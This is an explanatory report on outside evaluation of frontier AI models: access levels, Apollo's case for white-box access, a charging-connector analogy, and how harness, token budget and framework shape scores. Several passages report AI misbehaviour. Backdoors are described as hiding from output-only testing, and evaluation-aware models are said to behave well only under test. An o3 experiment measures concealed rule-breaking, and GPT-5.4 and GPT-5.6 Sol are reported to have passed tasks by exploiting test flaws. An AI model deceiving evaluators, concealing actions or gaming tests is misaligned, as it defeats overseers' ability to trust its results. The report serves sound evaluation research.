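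Deeper model access can partly make up for a lack of time. Suppose an evaluator wants to know the probability *p* that a model picks a particular option in a multiple-choice question. With black-box access, the evaluator has to ask *n* times and count, which gives a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If *p* is 1%, reducing the standard error to 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 attempts. An evaluator who can see token probabilities can read *p* from a single reply. Token probabilities help less when a model reasons before it answers, because *p* then depends on the reasoning, which varies between attempts.

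Other gaps are harder to close. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and an evaluator who sees only outputs may never type the trigger. Charnock and colleagues think finding a backdoor this way would remain very hard even with the full training data, but that white-box access would make it easier.

They combine the three aspects into Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

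| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Matching standard in the EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs, raw chain of thought, versions without harmlessness training, control over safety classifiers | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, assertions about internal tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, choice of sampling method, classifier responses | Deployment settings, methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
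| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, direct access to classifiers | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The last column is their interpretation of the Code, under which "appropriate" access may mean best practice, the state of the art or something beyond it. They classified each kind of access by what developers had already given. Black-box access before release is common, so it counts as best practice. OpenAI had offered fine-tuning and token probabilities, so those count as the state of the art. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model, so it goes beyond the state of the art.

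Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a step-change in capability, or cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for today's developers.

This method ties the standard to the behaviour of the companies it is meant to judge, so if every developer gave less access, "best practice" would fall too. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways and that meeting one of their levels may not be enough to comply with it. However, the time required by their lowest level, AL1, is based on the Code, not on current practice. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a quarter of that time, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

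### Levels of assurance and minimum conditions

An evaluator's access also limits how much anyone else can rely on its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues grade this reliability with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits:

- AAL-1, limited assurance, comes from a few weeks' work on one system, with API access to several versions of it and a small amount of non-public information.
- AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months. It requires grey-box access, extensive internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring, and it extends to the company's wider practices.
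- AAL-3, high assurance, involves several years of oversight with white-box access and the authority to examine any area of concern.
- AAL-4, very high assurance, requires continuous verification that could detect a company's active attempts to deceive the auditor.

They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of its models committing sabotage was, in their view, one of the first examples. They propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and consider the two highest levels infeasible for now. An audit at the lower levels can catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud.

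A standard endpoint would not prevent two of the errors that Brundage and colleagues warn about, because the developer decides which model sits behind it and when to change the settings. The first is "portfolio blindness". A developer keeps many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so an auditor can correctly find that the flagship is safe and miss a riskier model elsewhere. The second is "configuration drift", in which the developer changes a filter, a tool or a system prompt after the test and the finding no longer applies.

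Evaluators have also tried to set their own minimum terms. AEF-1, a standard published in 2025 by Stosz and colleagues and associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, one condition is technical access "sufficient" to assess the system characteristics the evaluator is testing. The standard also recommends giving evaluators system prompts, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant. If customers can fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

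AEF-1 is useful because it states the evaluators' terms before a particular negotiation begins. But its term "sufficient" is nearly as open to dispute as "appropriate" is in the Code. Charnock and colleagues criticize both documents for not saying concretely what kind of access an evaluator needs and when.

### Apollo's argument for going deeper

Evaluators argue that black-box access no longer works at all for some risks. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, bases this claim on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A deceptive model with this ability could behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

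Some evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour comes from an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, meaning rule-breaking that it concealed. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The experiment required deeper access than an ordinary API, which would not have let them edit the reasoning.

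Reading a model's chain of thought also misses cases in which the model recognises a test without writing this down. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model for such cases and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and explicit statements in only 0.8%. An outside evaluator with access to the chain of thought but not the activations would have seen only the 0.8%. Both numbers depend on how well Anthropic's probes work, but the eightfold difference is large enough that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model is unaware of one.

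Apollo Research makes three requests:

- Evaluators should at least receive raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations.
- If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its activations, evaluators should have an endpoint that does the same.
- Outside evaluators should generally get the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators. A company that refuses should have to show that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well.

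Apollo has an interest in deeper access, since it would make Apollo's own work more valuable. But much of the evidence comes from developers, who evidently find these methods useful enough to apply to their own models.

Equal access is probably the most practical of the requests, because it would keep up with developers' methods automatically, while a fixed list of access rights would soon be out of date. But a developer that tested less thoroughly would owe outsiders less access. The minimum in Apollo's first request would limit that problem.

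The request for a special endpoint also involves both permission and the plug. A developer that agreed to it would still have to build software that lets an outsider alter a model's activations without receiving the model itself. Similarly, Tesla's agreement with Ford was of little use to drivers until the charging stations had their new electronics.

### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment complements rather than replaces a developer's own work. Developers choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply, depending on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. Assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for training data and model weights, and should show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive it.

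The Forum ties access to three purposes. An assessor confirming the developer's results may need the model and a record of the original tests, or only documents if the task is to check the argument. An assessor checking whether the results hold up under different methods needs more hands-on use of the model. The third purpose is to supplement the developer's staff with outside expertise, for example in biosecurity.

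This sensibly avoids handing over material that nobody will use. A biologist checking whether a test measures the skills needed to make a weapon may have no use for gradients. Charnock and colleagues agree that needs vary and note that extra documents do little for an evaluator who has no time to read them.

The disagreement is over who decides what is necessary. The Forum says that a representative version of the model and existing documentation may be enough for open-ended testing, and that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". Charnock and colleagues include such a version in their lowest level, and Apollo treats it as part of the minimum. Under the Forum's approach the developer decides, although an evaluator often can't show that information matters before seeing it.

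The Forum also says that few organisations can do this work well, because it takes people who understand both AI and a field such as biology or cybersecurity. A right of access would not solve this problem, since evaluators would not have enough staff to use AL3 even if every developer offered it. Developers' other main concern is security, and some forms of access are meant to reduce that concern, such as tools that let evaluators analyse a model without receiving its weights.

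### Whether access itself can have a standard

A supporter of common standards can reply that definitions of access are standards too. The European Union, for example, requires public charging stations to let drivers pay on the spot, so they don't have to wait for their carmaker to reach a deal with the station's owner. Tesla's network in North America opened to one make of car at a time because no such rule applied to it.

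Shared definitions could make AI agreements easier to negotiate. A contract could specify "AL2 for 20 business days", and lawyers would only have to negotiate the exceptions. Charnock and colleagues expect emerging standards to reduce the time developers and evaluators spend on terms. Developers seem to want this too, since the Frontier Model Forum calls for clear guidelines on what access suits each type of assessment.

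Definitions would also make promises easier to enforce. A regulator could easily prove that five days fell short of a defined minimum of 20, but would struggle to prove that it was not "appropriate". Customers could use the same terms when they buy AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, and a purchasing rule could specify an assurance level. Developers could also state each evaluator's level of access in their published reports, so that readers could compare companies.

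The existing definitions are not yet good enough for this, because the two scales look alike but measure different things. AL2 and AAL-2 both involve grey-box access, but AL2 can last 20 business days, while AAL-2 takes months and includes staff interviews. AL3 requires somewhat more than 20 days, while AAL-3 takes several years. A contract that specified only "level 2" would invite the kind of misunderstanding the scales are meant to prevent. The two groups could fix this fairly easily by publishing a table that converts between the scales or by agreeing on different names.

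A minimum standard can also discourage developers from offering more than it requires. If AL1 became the accepted term for adequate access, a developer that had been willing to offer token probabilities might stop at AL1 and still claim to follow best practice. This was less of a risk with Europe's charging law because operators could earn money by adding connectors beyond the required one. AI developers have no comparable reward for giving evaluators more than the minimum.

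The harder problem is that a definition doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Anthropic had signed the Code, which sets a benchmark of 20 business days, before the hurried tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was not necessarily a breach, because the Code allows for exceptions, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. But it shows that even a precise number that a developer has endorsed may have little effect without enforcement. Now that the Commission can impose fines, how long developers let evaluations run will be a better test of whether a shared definition can change what they grant.

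## Whether AI developers have a reason to adopt a common interface

Regulators would need fines less if AI developers had their own reasons to want a common interface. Carmakers came to want Tesla's connector because it helped them sell cars. Economic theory explains why a company might make its products compatible with its rivals' or refuse to, and one economist has tested the theory on electric cars.

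### Why a firm may prefer incompatibility

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as other people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives the telephone as an example of a direct effect, since each new subscriber is another person to call. The effect can also be indirect. A popular computer attracts more software, and a popular charging connector attracts more stations, which make cars with that connector more appealing.

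If two companies' products are compatible, a buyer of either joins a network that includes both companies' users. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is what the product is worth to that buyer with no network, *y* is the number of users the buyer expects the network to have, and *v*(*y*) is the value of a network that size. If *A* is the highest *r* of any buyer and *z* is the total number of units sold, a company can charge *A* + *v*(*y*) − *z*. The model considers only outcomes in which buyers' expectations prove correct.

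Suppose that *A* is 10, that production costs nothing, and that each user values a network of 14 people at 18 and a network of 20 people at 20. Two companies sell incompatible products, and buyers expect the first to dominate. The first company can charge 28 minus the number of units it sells, so it earns the most by selling 14 units at a price of 14. The second company has no network and could attract buyers only by paying them to take its product. If the products become compatible, the companies share a network of 20, and each sells 10 units at a price of 10.

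| | Incompatible | Compatible |
|---|---|---|
| First company's profit | 196 | 100 |
| Second company's profit | 0 | 100 |
| Buyers' surplus (what they would have paid beyond the price) | 98 | 200 |
| Total | 294 | 400 |

The first company loses almost half its profit, so it will resist. The two companies together gain only 4, so they would jointly reject compatibility if it cost them more than that, even though buyers would gain 102. Katz and Shapiro conclude more generally that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. Firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

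Economists disagree about whether this justifies a mandate. Farrell and Klemperer, in a survey of research on network effects and the costs of switching products, conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often, and they favour public policy that encourages compatibility. Vanberg (2005), in *Network Externalities and Interconnection Incentives*, expects markets to connect rival networks while preserving variety, and doubts that a government requirement could do better. The answer depends largely on how companies act once their rivals' customers can use what they build.

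### Li's model of the American charging market

*Compatibility and Investment in the U.S. Electric Vehicle Market* (Li, 2019) estimates the effect a single fast-charging standard would have had in the United States between 2011 and 2015. In that period, Nissan was building CHAdeMO stations, BMW CCS1 stations and Tesla Superchargers. The data cover new-car registrations by model and quarter in 365 metropolitan areas, and the location, opening date and connector of charging stations. Li also used surveys of income and commuting to help identify which stations would be useful to drivers in each area.

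In the first half of the model, car buyers compare plug-in cars with one another and with other cars. A plug-in car's appeal depends on its price, range and other features, and on two measures of charging. One is the number of local chargers, weighted toward places where people work. The other is the number of pairs of cities a driver could travel between using fast chargers, with no gap longer than the car's range.

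Carmakers tend to build charging stations where they expect to sell cars, so simply comparing stations with sales could confuse cause and effect. To avoid this problem, Li used changes in state subsidies and the arrival of stations that the federal government funded under a 2009 stimulus law. Both changed the number of chargers for reasons that probably had little to do with local demand at the time.

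The second half of the model describes carmakers, which decide how many stations to build and where. Li inferred from their past choices that a fast-charging station cost about $10,000 a year. In the simulation, every fast-charging car could use every fast charger, and Nissan, BMW and Tesla took turns revising their building plans until none could gain by changing. One check on the buyers' half is the model's estimate that access to CHAdeMO stations was worth $426 to the average Tesla buyer, which is close to the $450 Tesla charged for an adapter that gave this access.

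| 2011 to 2015 | Three standards | One standard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in cars sold | 488,000 | 590,000 | +20.8% |
| Charging locations built by the three carmakers | 1,869 | 1,816 | −2.8% |
| Nissan's profit | $1,132m | $936m | −$196m |
| BMW's profit | $268m | $937m | +$669m |
| Tesla's profit | $2,161m | $3,417m | +$1,256m |
| Consumer surplus | | | +$490m |

Carmakers invest less in charging stations under a common standard because each station gives its builder less of an advantage over rivals. A station that only Nissans and other CHAdeMO cars can use helps Nissan take sales from Tesla and BMW, but one that every electric car can use makes rivals' cars better too. A theoretical model by Müller, an economist at the European University Institute, has the same mechanism. In the model, closed access gives a carmaker a stronger reason to build stations, but open access can still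 lead to more electric cars and higher welfare.

Welfare rises in Li's simulation despite the lower investment because drivers gain access to existing stations and carmakers stop duplicating one another's work. In a version that fixed the number of stations but let carmakers move them, the number of metropolitan areas with a fast charger rose from 179 to 339. Moving the stations seems to account for most of the benefit, since sales of plug-in cars rose by only 5.5% when Li opened all the stations but left them where they were. A common standard is therefore worth much more if it arrives before companies decide where to build.

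Nissan lost because it had by far the largest network of the three, as Katz and Shapiro's theory predicts. Tesla gained most because its cars had a range of about 200 miles and could reach everyone else's stations, while most rivals' cars could travel only about 80 miles, too little to cover the 100 to 150 miles between Superchargers. By 2022 Tesla had the network worth keeping exclusive. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Competition for a New Automobile Technology and Impact of Station Build-out*, Chattopadhyaya simulated a large public charging programme starting in 2010 and found that it would have weakened Tesla's market power by making its exclusive stations less valuable.

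### How far to trust the numbers

The widely quoted gain to consumers is the least certain of Li's results. Its standard error is $1,146 million, more than twice the estimate, so the data cannot rule out a loss. The $1,852 million rise in carmakers' profits is much more certain, with a standard error of $288 million. The paper puts the total gain in welfare at $2,290 million, $52 million less than the sum of these two figures. That gap matches the fall in the number of charging locations to three decimal places, so the total probably includes the count of locations by mistake, but the error is too small to affect the conclusion.

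The fall in investment may also result from a limit in Li's model. To keep the calculation manageable, Li did not let any carmaker build more stations than it had built in reality. BMW and Tesla reached that limit both with and without a common standard, so the whole reduction came from Nissan. Without the limit, BMW and Tesla might have built enough stations for total investment to rise instead.

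The simulation also holds car prices and battery ranges fixed. In practice, carmakers could have charged more for cars that had become more useful, which would have moved some of the gain from drivers to manufacturers. The simulation does not subtract the cost of converting cars and stations, so the gain is the most that society should have been willing to pay for the conversion.

These figures come from the January 2019 version. Li's website lists a later version, dated August 2023, which was in its second round of revisions at the *American Economic Review*. *Research Statement* (Li, 2022) still reported a rise of about 20% in electric car sales and less duplicate investment. The direction of the result has held up, but the dollar amounts are provisional.

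### Who would gain from a common evaluation interface

Evaluators would gain most directly, since they would spend less time connecting their tests and could compare results more easily. The interface would also have a network effect, because each developer that adopted it would make it more useful to every evaluator, and each new evaluator would give developers access to more tests.

Smaller developers resemble the firms with small networks in Katz and Shapiro's theory. An evaluator with few staff will usually connect to the best-known models first. If adding another company's model took minutes, lesser-known developers would get more attention, and a good result would help them persuade customers who had never heard of them. They would still have to build and maintain the endpoint, with fewer engineers than their larger rivals.

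With a common interface, customers could compare models before buying. Insurers could use evaluation results to decide which developers to cover and at what price, and governments could divide up the testing instead of repeating it. According to Brundage and colleagues, all these groups need ways to check that promised safeguards exist, but the details are often confidential and take expertise to interpret.

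The largest developers, whose models evaluators most need to examine, would gain the least from a common interface. Government institutes already test their models, and customers already know their names. Comparable results might even show that a famous company's model was less safe than a cheaper rival's.

### The difference between a customer and an inspected firm

Ford adopted Tesla's connector because Ford's customers wanted to use Superchargers. Making a chatbot easier for AISI to test doesn't improve the answers its users get. The network effect among evaluators therefore doesn't increase a developer's sales, except perhaps to customers who read evaluation reports.

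Testing can also hurt the company that allows it. A driver who plugs in gets electricity, but a developer that opens its model to an evaluator spends staff time and may receive a finding that delays a release or embarrasses the company. An interface that reveals more problems may therefore do the developer more harm in the short run.

Suppose a common interface saves a developer $1 million in staff time on each release but raises the chance that an evaluator finds a serious problem from 5% to 10%. If fixing the problem takes four weeks and each week of delay costs $20 million, the expected cost of delay rises by $4 million. On those figures the developer should refuse the interface, because it would lose a net $3 million per release. But it should accept if releasing the model with the problem would later cost it more than $60 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, because the additional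 5-percentage-point chance of discovery would then avoid more than $3 million in expected losses. The developer's interest in being tested therefore depends heavily on how much of the damage from a faulty model it expects to pay for.

Companies sometimes organise their own safety inspections, as they did with early boilers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes a boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the first of the German inspection organisations known as TÜV. But a boiler explosion destroys the owner's property, whereas if a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people with no connection to the developer.

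A common interface could even weaken inspection by making evaluators easier to replace. Drivers benefit from being able to switch to a cheaper charging network, but a developer that can easily change evaluators could replace a strict one with a more lenient one. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, a client that also paid it millions in consulting fees. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers.

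Koivula and Tlaie would take the choice away from developers. Leading companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the evaluators. A contribution of 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large American company pays for a financial audit. The fund would have a good reason to require a common interface, because it would be paying for the time evaluators spent on incompatible ones. But a company that disliked the results could stop contributing unless the law required it to pay.

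### Why a developer might still agree

A developer has to create accounts, prepare model versions, write instructions and answer questions for each outside evaluator. A common interface would let it do most of this once, freeing engineers for other work. The saving grows with the number of evaluators, so it matters most to the large developers, which otherwise have the least to gain.

Credibility is also worth money, particularly in sales to hospitals, banks and other customers that face serious consequences if a model fails. Brundage and colleagues warn against companies "checking their own homework", and for the same reason these customers would trust an outsider's test results more than the developer's own, especially if the developer had not designed the interface.

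Governments may give developers the strongest commercial reason to adopt a common interface. Britain, the United States and the European Union can each ask to test the same model in the weeks before its release. With a common interface, a developer could build one endpoint for all three. Governments would not have to share their questions, which may draw on classified information, because a secret test can run over a standard connection.

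A developer might also support a rule that it would never adopt alone. If one company gives evaluators four weeks and its competitors give them five days, the cautious company may lose customers while it waits. Requiring every company to allow the same tests for the same time would remove that disadvantage. This could explain why a company would lobby for a common requirement that its own voluntary practice doesn't meet.

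These reasons are much weaker for access to a model's internals, which takes more staff time, makes unwelcome findings more likely, and puts more of the developer's secrets at risk.

### Levers that could replace customer demand

A government or insurer can give developers a reason that their ordinary customers don't, by making the interface a condition of something they want.

| Lever | What the developer wants | Whom it reaches | Main weakness |
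|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | A government contract | Developers that sell to government | May cover only the version sold |
| Insurance | Cheaper or broader cover | Developers that insure against AI risks | Insurers may refuse to cover AI at all |
| State law | To avoid penalties | Large developers within the state's reach | California's law requires disclosure, not access |
| US access before release | To release on schedule | Developers of the most capable models | The government has kept the terms secret |

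Government procurement is the closest substitute for the Superchargers as an incentive, because the buyer can withhold a contract that the developer wants. Brundage and colleagues recommend purchasing rules that are strictest for uses such as health and defence, and those rules could also specify the interface. But the federal charging grants did not stop carmakers from abandoning CCS1, and a developer that earns most of its money from private customers could likewise decide that a government contract isn't worth the conditions.

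Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that pass outside tests, as Koivula and Tlaie propose. But one flaw in a widely used model could cause losses around the world at the same time, whereas a car insurer can expect that most of its customers won't crash on the same day. Insurance therefore suits frequent, limited losses, such as faulty code or leaked customer data, better than the catastrophes that frontier evaluators mainly study. Insurers have also asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide those requests quickly. If regulators allow broad exclusions, there will be no premium to reduce for the excluded risks. Stronger liability laws would help with both limited and catastrophic losses by making developers pay for more of the harm.

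California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much third-party evaluators helped assess its catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by reporting that none did. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A state could go further, as California did when it tied car credits to a connector. But the federal government might challenge such a law in court, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to contest state AI laws.

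The strongest pressure on AI developers in the United States now comes from the federal government. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. A developer that has seen a competitor lose 19 days of sales has a strong reason to cooperate, even if the framework is formally voluntary.

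Very little is public about the framework's technical terms. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding details in early November. The order sets a maximum of 30 days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice uses as a benchmark for adequate time. The limit does not settle whether testers access the model through an API or on the developer's premises, or whether they get a version without safeguards.

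That secrecy limits how much the order can help establish a common interface. Developers may be building endpoints for the government that other evaluators could also use, but outsiders have no published specification to follow when writing their software. The government could publish the request format, the types of model version it expects and the records it keeps without revealing any of its test questions. Developers could then offer METR or Apollo Research the same connection, although the order would not require them to.

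## Whether a common test setup measures models well

A common interface is worth building only if readers can compare the results obtained through it. A model's score depends on the harness and on the budget, which is the number of tokens the model may read and write before the test stops. This makes a score more like an electric car's range than the energy in its battery. Range varies with speed, weather and load, so regulators publish a figure from a fixed driving test. Buyers can use that figure to compare cars, but it doesn't tell them how far a careful driver could get.

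### Three claims and three setups

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators ties the choice of setup to what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim | Recommended setup |
|---|---|
| Strongest performance: the model can do a type of task when evaluators try hard to draw the ability out | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably use |
| Comparison: one model outperforms another under equal conditions | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a small set chosen in advance |
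| Strength of safeguards: the model's protections hold against a certain kind of attacker | A test that matches that attacker's skill and resources, within a stated budget |

A single run can rarely show both how models compare and the best each can do, because a harness that is the same for every model may lack a feature that one of them needs. OpenAI gives the example of compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session so that the model can keep working. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness used compaction. A comparison without it would test every model under the same conditions but underestimate GPT-5.5.

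If evaluators tune the harness separately for each model, OpenAI wants them to label the result a comparison of whole systems. Readers then know that a gap between two scores may come from the harness.

### Codex as a company's own plug

OpenAI's request that evaluators run at least a baseline through Codex looks a lot like Tesla's offer of its connector. In each case, a company designed an interface around its own products, gained many users and then asked outsiders to connect through it. Tesla published its design files, and the command-line version of Codex is open source. OpenAI also suggests using Codex as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents, including other companies' agents.

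OpenAI's stated reason is that its customers are likely to use the models through Codex, so a test through a "stripped-down model interface" could miss things that customers can do. Tesla had no equivalent argument, since its plug delivered the same electricity as any other. Testing as OpenAI requests also tends to raise its models' scores in tests for dangerous abilities. A company trying to hide a risk would not want that, although high scores are also good advertising.

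In February, METR (2026) tested whether developers' harnesses draw more capability out of models than its own general-purpose defaults, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and results. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions and several more rate them, and the software carries out the highest-rated action. METR compared GPT-5 in Codex with earlier results from Triframe, and Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code with ReAct. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each harness came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

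One likely explanation is that people mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a test by offering more help, even though no user was present. METR also acknowledged that its versions of both harnesses were rough, and that GPT-5-Codex, a variant of the model, might do much better in Codex. It doubted that the variant would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large effect.

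This result weakens OpenAI's case but doesn't refute it, because the two models METR tested came out in August and November 2025, and OpenAI's evidence about compaction concerns a later model. Codex is a sensible baseline for OpenAI's own models if evaluators also try other harnesses. It is a poor choice for ranking companies against each other, because OpenAI has optimised it for its own models, and a low score for Claude could reflect an unfamiliar tool.

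### How much the budget matters

The evidence on token budgets is stronger. OpenAI cites AISI tests in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. The tests used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and a 59% gain would take a model from 10 of them to about 16. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish the range, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

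*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, using one ReAct-style harness built in Inspect. Each model attempted each task ten times. In half the attempts, the software told the model whether its answer was right, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer had been saved. The model could keep submitting new answers in both cases.

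| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
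| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are averages with a spread almost as big as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The software gains are small partly because the budgets were already generous. AISI reported that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when measured from a budget of 1 million tokens instead. HealthBench is the real exception, since every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

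These figures also somewhat overstate the models' performance. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback on whether the model was right and 9.3 without it. Runs with feedback resemble hacking fairly well, because an intruder finds out at once whether a break-in has worked. They are less like a request for expert advice, because the person asking has no answer key.

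The token budget can change how fast models appear to improve, as well as how capable they appear. AISI estimates a time horizon for hacking tasks, based on an 80% chance of success instead of METR's 50%. For the best recent models, this horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. The trend for models released over the previous year also became about 60% steeper.

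Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly as *t*^*k*, where *t* is the time a skilled person would take and *k* is between 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Only the newest models have much chance of completing the longest tasks, so a standard that set one budget for all models would underestimate new models by more each year.

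Spending more does not always help, though. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, 32 million instead of 8 million, its time horizon barely changed. Evaluators therefore need a way to tell when a budget is large enough. McFadyen and colleagues use the gain from the last doubling:

*g* = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

The rate of improvement, *g*, is the number of percentage points a model's score gains for each tenfold increase in tokens, and a value below 1 is treated as a sign that the curve has flattened. If a model scores 50% at 25 million tokens and 51% at 50 million, *g* is about 3.3, so the score is still rising and 51% is only a lower bound on what the model can score. By this test, all ten models that AISI ran on a set of 71 shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

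### What happened when METR changed its software

METR has directly tested whether changing the evaluation framework changes models' scores. It had run its evaluations on Vivaria, which it built in 2023, and switched to Inspect for the January 2026 version of its time-horizon estimates. Before switching, it ran the same tasks on both frameworks with five models (METR, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon in Vivaria | In Inspect | Change |
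|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

The ranking stayed the same, and every new estimate fell within the old margin of error. The gaps between models changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 1.3 times o3's in Vivaria and 2.1 times in Inspect. Much of this change is due to chance, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria when METR compared their scores task by task, and METR thinks its Vivaria harness and prompts suited them slightly better. Because some models gained and others lost, no single conversion factor can turn Vivaria scores into Inspect scores.

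The choice of tasks affected the results more than the software did. In the same update, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for frontier models' time horizons, measured since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. When METR ran three models on the new suite in both frameworks, the results were nearly identical.

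Sharing Inspect therefore seems safe enough for broad comparisons, as long as evaluators also share the tasks and the harness. But when METR moved to Inspect, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its old series, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Evaluators can't re-test a model that no longer runs, whereas an old car can still use a new charging station through an adapter. Anyone who changes a common test setup should therefore run the old and new versions side by side while enough models are still available.

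### Successes that may not count

Evaluators who agree on the tasks, harness and budget can still disagree about what counts as success. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the test, and removing those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

The gap was far wider for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating. Discarding the disputed attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The estimates vary so much because METR fits a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer and takes the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, that point depends on the few longest tasks, and discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data on several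 of them. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them to judge whether the model cheated. METR also believes that the prompts in its harness and the wording of a task influence how often a model tries to cheat.

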